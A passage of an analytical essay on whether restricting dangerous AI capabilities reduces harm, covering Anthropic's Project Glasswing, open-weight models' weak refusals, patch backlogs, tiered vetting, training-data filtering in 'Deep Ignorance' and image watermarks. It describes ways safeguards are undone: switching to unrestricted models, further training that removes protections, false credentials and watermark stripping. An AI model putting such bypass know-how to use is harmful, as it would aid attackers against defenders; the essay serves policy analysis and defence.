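A developer can estimate b by testing its own product, but it can't see what users do after they leave. No developer appears to have published a figure for d, and most of the public evidence shows only that switching is easy.

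The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described a test by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly reported that open models' safeguards barely hindered the institute's testers.

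Open models are also cheap. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some attackers may therefore choose an open model before a restricted one has refused them, in which case s is lower than the restricted companies' market share suggests.

At least some attackers use such tools. Researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The finding doesn't show whether a restricted product had first refused the attackers' requests.

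Companies could gather better evidence by introducing a restriction country by country. Competitors could then check whether similar requests rose on their own products when and where the restriction took effect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about threats and could run this comparison. This comparison would miss anyone who moved to a downloaded model.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* provides more evidence on u. It gives August 2026 scores for Z.ai's next model and for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. The last column uses the ratio of these scores as u and keeps the other illustrative numbers.

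| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | Ratio | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 1.01 | 36% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 0.70 | 47% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 | 0.53 | 53% |

The near-tie on CyberGym is weak evidence that the models are equal. The research group Epoch AI suspects that the test can no longer separate the best models because they have essentially reached the top of it. Benchmark scores also don't measure how often criminals would succeed. The harder tests do suggest that in August, restricting the strongest model still denied some capability to people who switched to another model.

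### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos models are the clearest case of a company using a restriction to gain time. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic, 2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

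About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing at the start, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That month the company also released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with classifiers around it. Selected defenders were therefore the only users of an Anthropic model of this class for about two months, though the company kept the versions with fewer safeguards for approved users.

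Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on the size of the advance. It separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of using the flaw). For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

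The advance in finding flaws was less clear. Newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

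If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mostly withheld the ability to build working exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. A hospital's software supplier, for example, can repair a flaw without building an exploit for it. The ability still helps defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

### What the partners found and fixed

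By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic raised its count to at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July. That count relies on a survey of some of the partners and includes flaws whether or not they have been repaired.

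Repairs are easier to follow in open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found. It gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
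| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, about one in seven, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. The two counts cover different severities, but they show little sign that maintainers were catching up.

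Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 entries as fixed, only 15 more than in September, and nearly eight times that number as duplicates. The ledger omits most details until a disclosure period ends, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained about the secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He welcomed the discoveries but found the data "fishy" and objected to having to trust the company.

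The main shortage is people. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, but still had to read all of them. Companies that repair their own code move faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Anthropic has responded by moving some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits may help maintainers write patches, but they don't pay maintainers for the time they spend reviewing them.

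### Do the repairs arrive in time?

The time available depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, measured with GLM-5.3. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, using older models. The research group Lyptus found about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates agree closely enough to plan with, but all are averages of past lags. AISI warned that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump of April 2026.

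If the October lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would equal it in October or November 2026. A repair has to go through several steps before then:

1. **Somebody confirms the flaw and reports it.** By November this had happened to only a minority of the possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.
2. **The maintainer writes a patch.** For serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, this took two weeks on average in the cases that Anthropic had seen by May.
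3. **The maintainer releases it.** By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
4. **Users install it.** Anthropic's dashboard counts patches and does not track installations.

A flaw that went through these steps without delay could have had a patch by the end of April, leaving a hospital about five months to install it. Most flaws did not go through so smoothly. If maintainers patch 12% of the reported flaws before open models catch up, and 60% of users install each patch, the patches remove only about 7% of the exposure from the reported flaws. The 60% is invented, and the true benefit could be larger if maintainers repaired the most dangerous flaws first.

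Releasing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less if attackers can work from the fix alone. Software makers would do better to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

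Attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic. The restriction may have helped, but attackers may also have found most of the flaws unattractive, had easier ways in, or carried out attacks that nobody has noticed yet. Schedules for patching hospital equipment shouldn't depend on the number of exploited flaws staying low.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that progress in open models had made it irrelevant whether to restrict Mythos. The formula gives a reason to doubt this. With the earlier illustrative numbers, if open models go from half as useful to equally useful, the reduction in harm drops from 54% to 36%. It reaches zero only if open models are equally useful and every blocked user switches to them. The argument is much stronger for state-backed hackers, who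 will switch, than for a teenager who gives up after a refusal.

Restrictions of this kind have also spread. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company delayed releasing the parameters because of the cyber risk. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's temporary limits raised s for a while and gave defenders some extra time. They are notable because an open-weight developer usually has the least to gain from waiting.

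Selective access depends on good vetting. Anthropic's programme for security professionals now has three tiers. The Hacker News reported that in one test on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards in the defensive tier blocked 46 of 50 attack tasks. The tier for people who test systems by attacking them blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. An attacker who got into that tier with false credentials would meet no other restriction in the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised another concern, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

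### Filtering what an open model learns

For a safeguard to remain in a downloaded model, it has to be part of the model's parameters and harder to undo than refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned dangerous material would be harder to adapt for harmful use.

They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model saw all the text. For the others, the researchers removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons:

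1. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 biology papers.
2. A simple program searched every training document for the terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need another look.
3. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the third step and removed everything the word list caught, which was between 8% and 9% of the documents.

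The researchers measured the result with harmless questions about topics close to biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original four-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess without reading them. The filtered models scored about as badly as chance on questions that didn't let them compare the choices. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

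The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled a rival method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a topic, but did not affect the filtering.

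Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the missing information. A filtered model answered well when it received a paper's abstract with the question, because it could still read and reason. An agent with web search could find such information itself. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complemented each other, but no defense the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied information. They also tried teaching models false biology and found no convincing benefit.

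The 10,000 steps may be a weak barrier, since O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think the training material would be harder to get, because their own dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to make and an attacker would need more dangerous text. That is plausible, though they did not test how much of this text an attacker would need.

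The models were also small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Later work has extended the idea to protein models, but AISI doubts that the effect survives further training in those models. This matters a great deal because resistance to further training was the main appeal of the 2025 result.

Filtering training text appears to work for precise facts that come from a small part of that text. But models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into producing it, perhaps because rudeness takes no special knowledge. Filtering also suits cybersecurity poorly, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

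In terms of displacement, filtering lowers u, because a blocked user who switches to a filtered open model gets less help there. This works only if the best open models are filtered. If even one capable model is unfiltered, blocked users can switch to it, and its developer may have no reason to follow a standard that its competitors wrote.

### Labels and watermarks on images

A faked photograph usually does its harm on a social network, after it has left the product that made it. Two safeguards can stay with the image when it leaves. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to the image file, of the tool that made the image and any later edits. The main standard for these labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose labels the public sees under the name Content Credentials. A watermark is a pattern in the image itself that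 a detector can find but people can't see.

The label carries more information than a watermark, and its signature reveals tampering. But a screenshot doesn't include the label, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. A watermark is more likely to survive copying and resizing, although researchers have removed many kinds in tests. Reading a watermark also requires the right detector, and a detector that everyone can use helps attackers check whether they have removed the mark.

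Large developers have adopted both labels and watermarks. OpenAI began attaching C2PA labels to its images in 2024, and Google said in 2025 that it had put its SynthID watermark into more than ten billion images and other items. Adoption has been weaker among the sites where people see images. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight large platforms, several of which belonged to companies that had publicly supported the C2PA standard. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video, but seven of the eight platforms failed it.

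If 80% of faked images come from tools that add a mark, half the platforms keep the mark, and half of those show it to viewers, then only 20% of the fakes reach people with a warning. These numbers are illustrative, but in a case like this, another developer promising to mark its images would help less than a platform deciding to read the marks that already exist.

Lawmakers started with developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it. This rule was originally due to start in August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act puts a similar duty on companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and also requires them to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment extended the California law beyond developers. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for provenance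 data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it shows that AI made an image, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer generators that leave out the required mark.

The hosting rule is meant to limit displacement, in which someone who wants an unmarked fake downloads an open-weight generator instead. It doesn't affect copies that people already have, or prevent a skilled user from switching the marking off. Marking will therefore expose careless users more often than determined ones. A platform that shows the marks should avoid implying that an unmarked image is genuine, since the most carefully made fakes are likely to have no mark.
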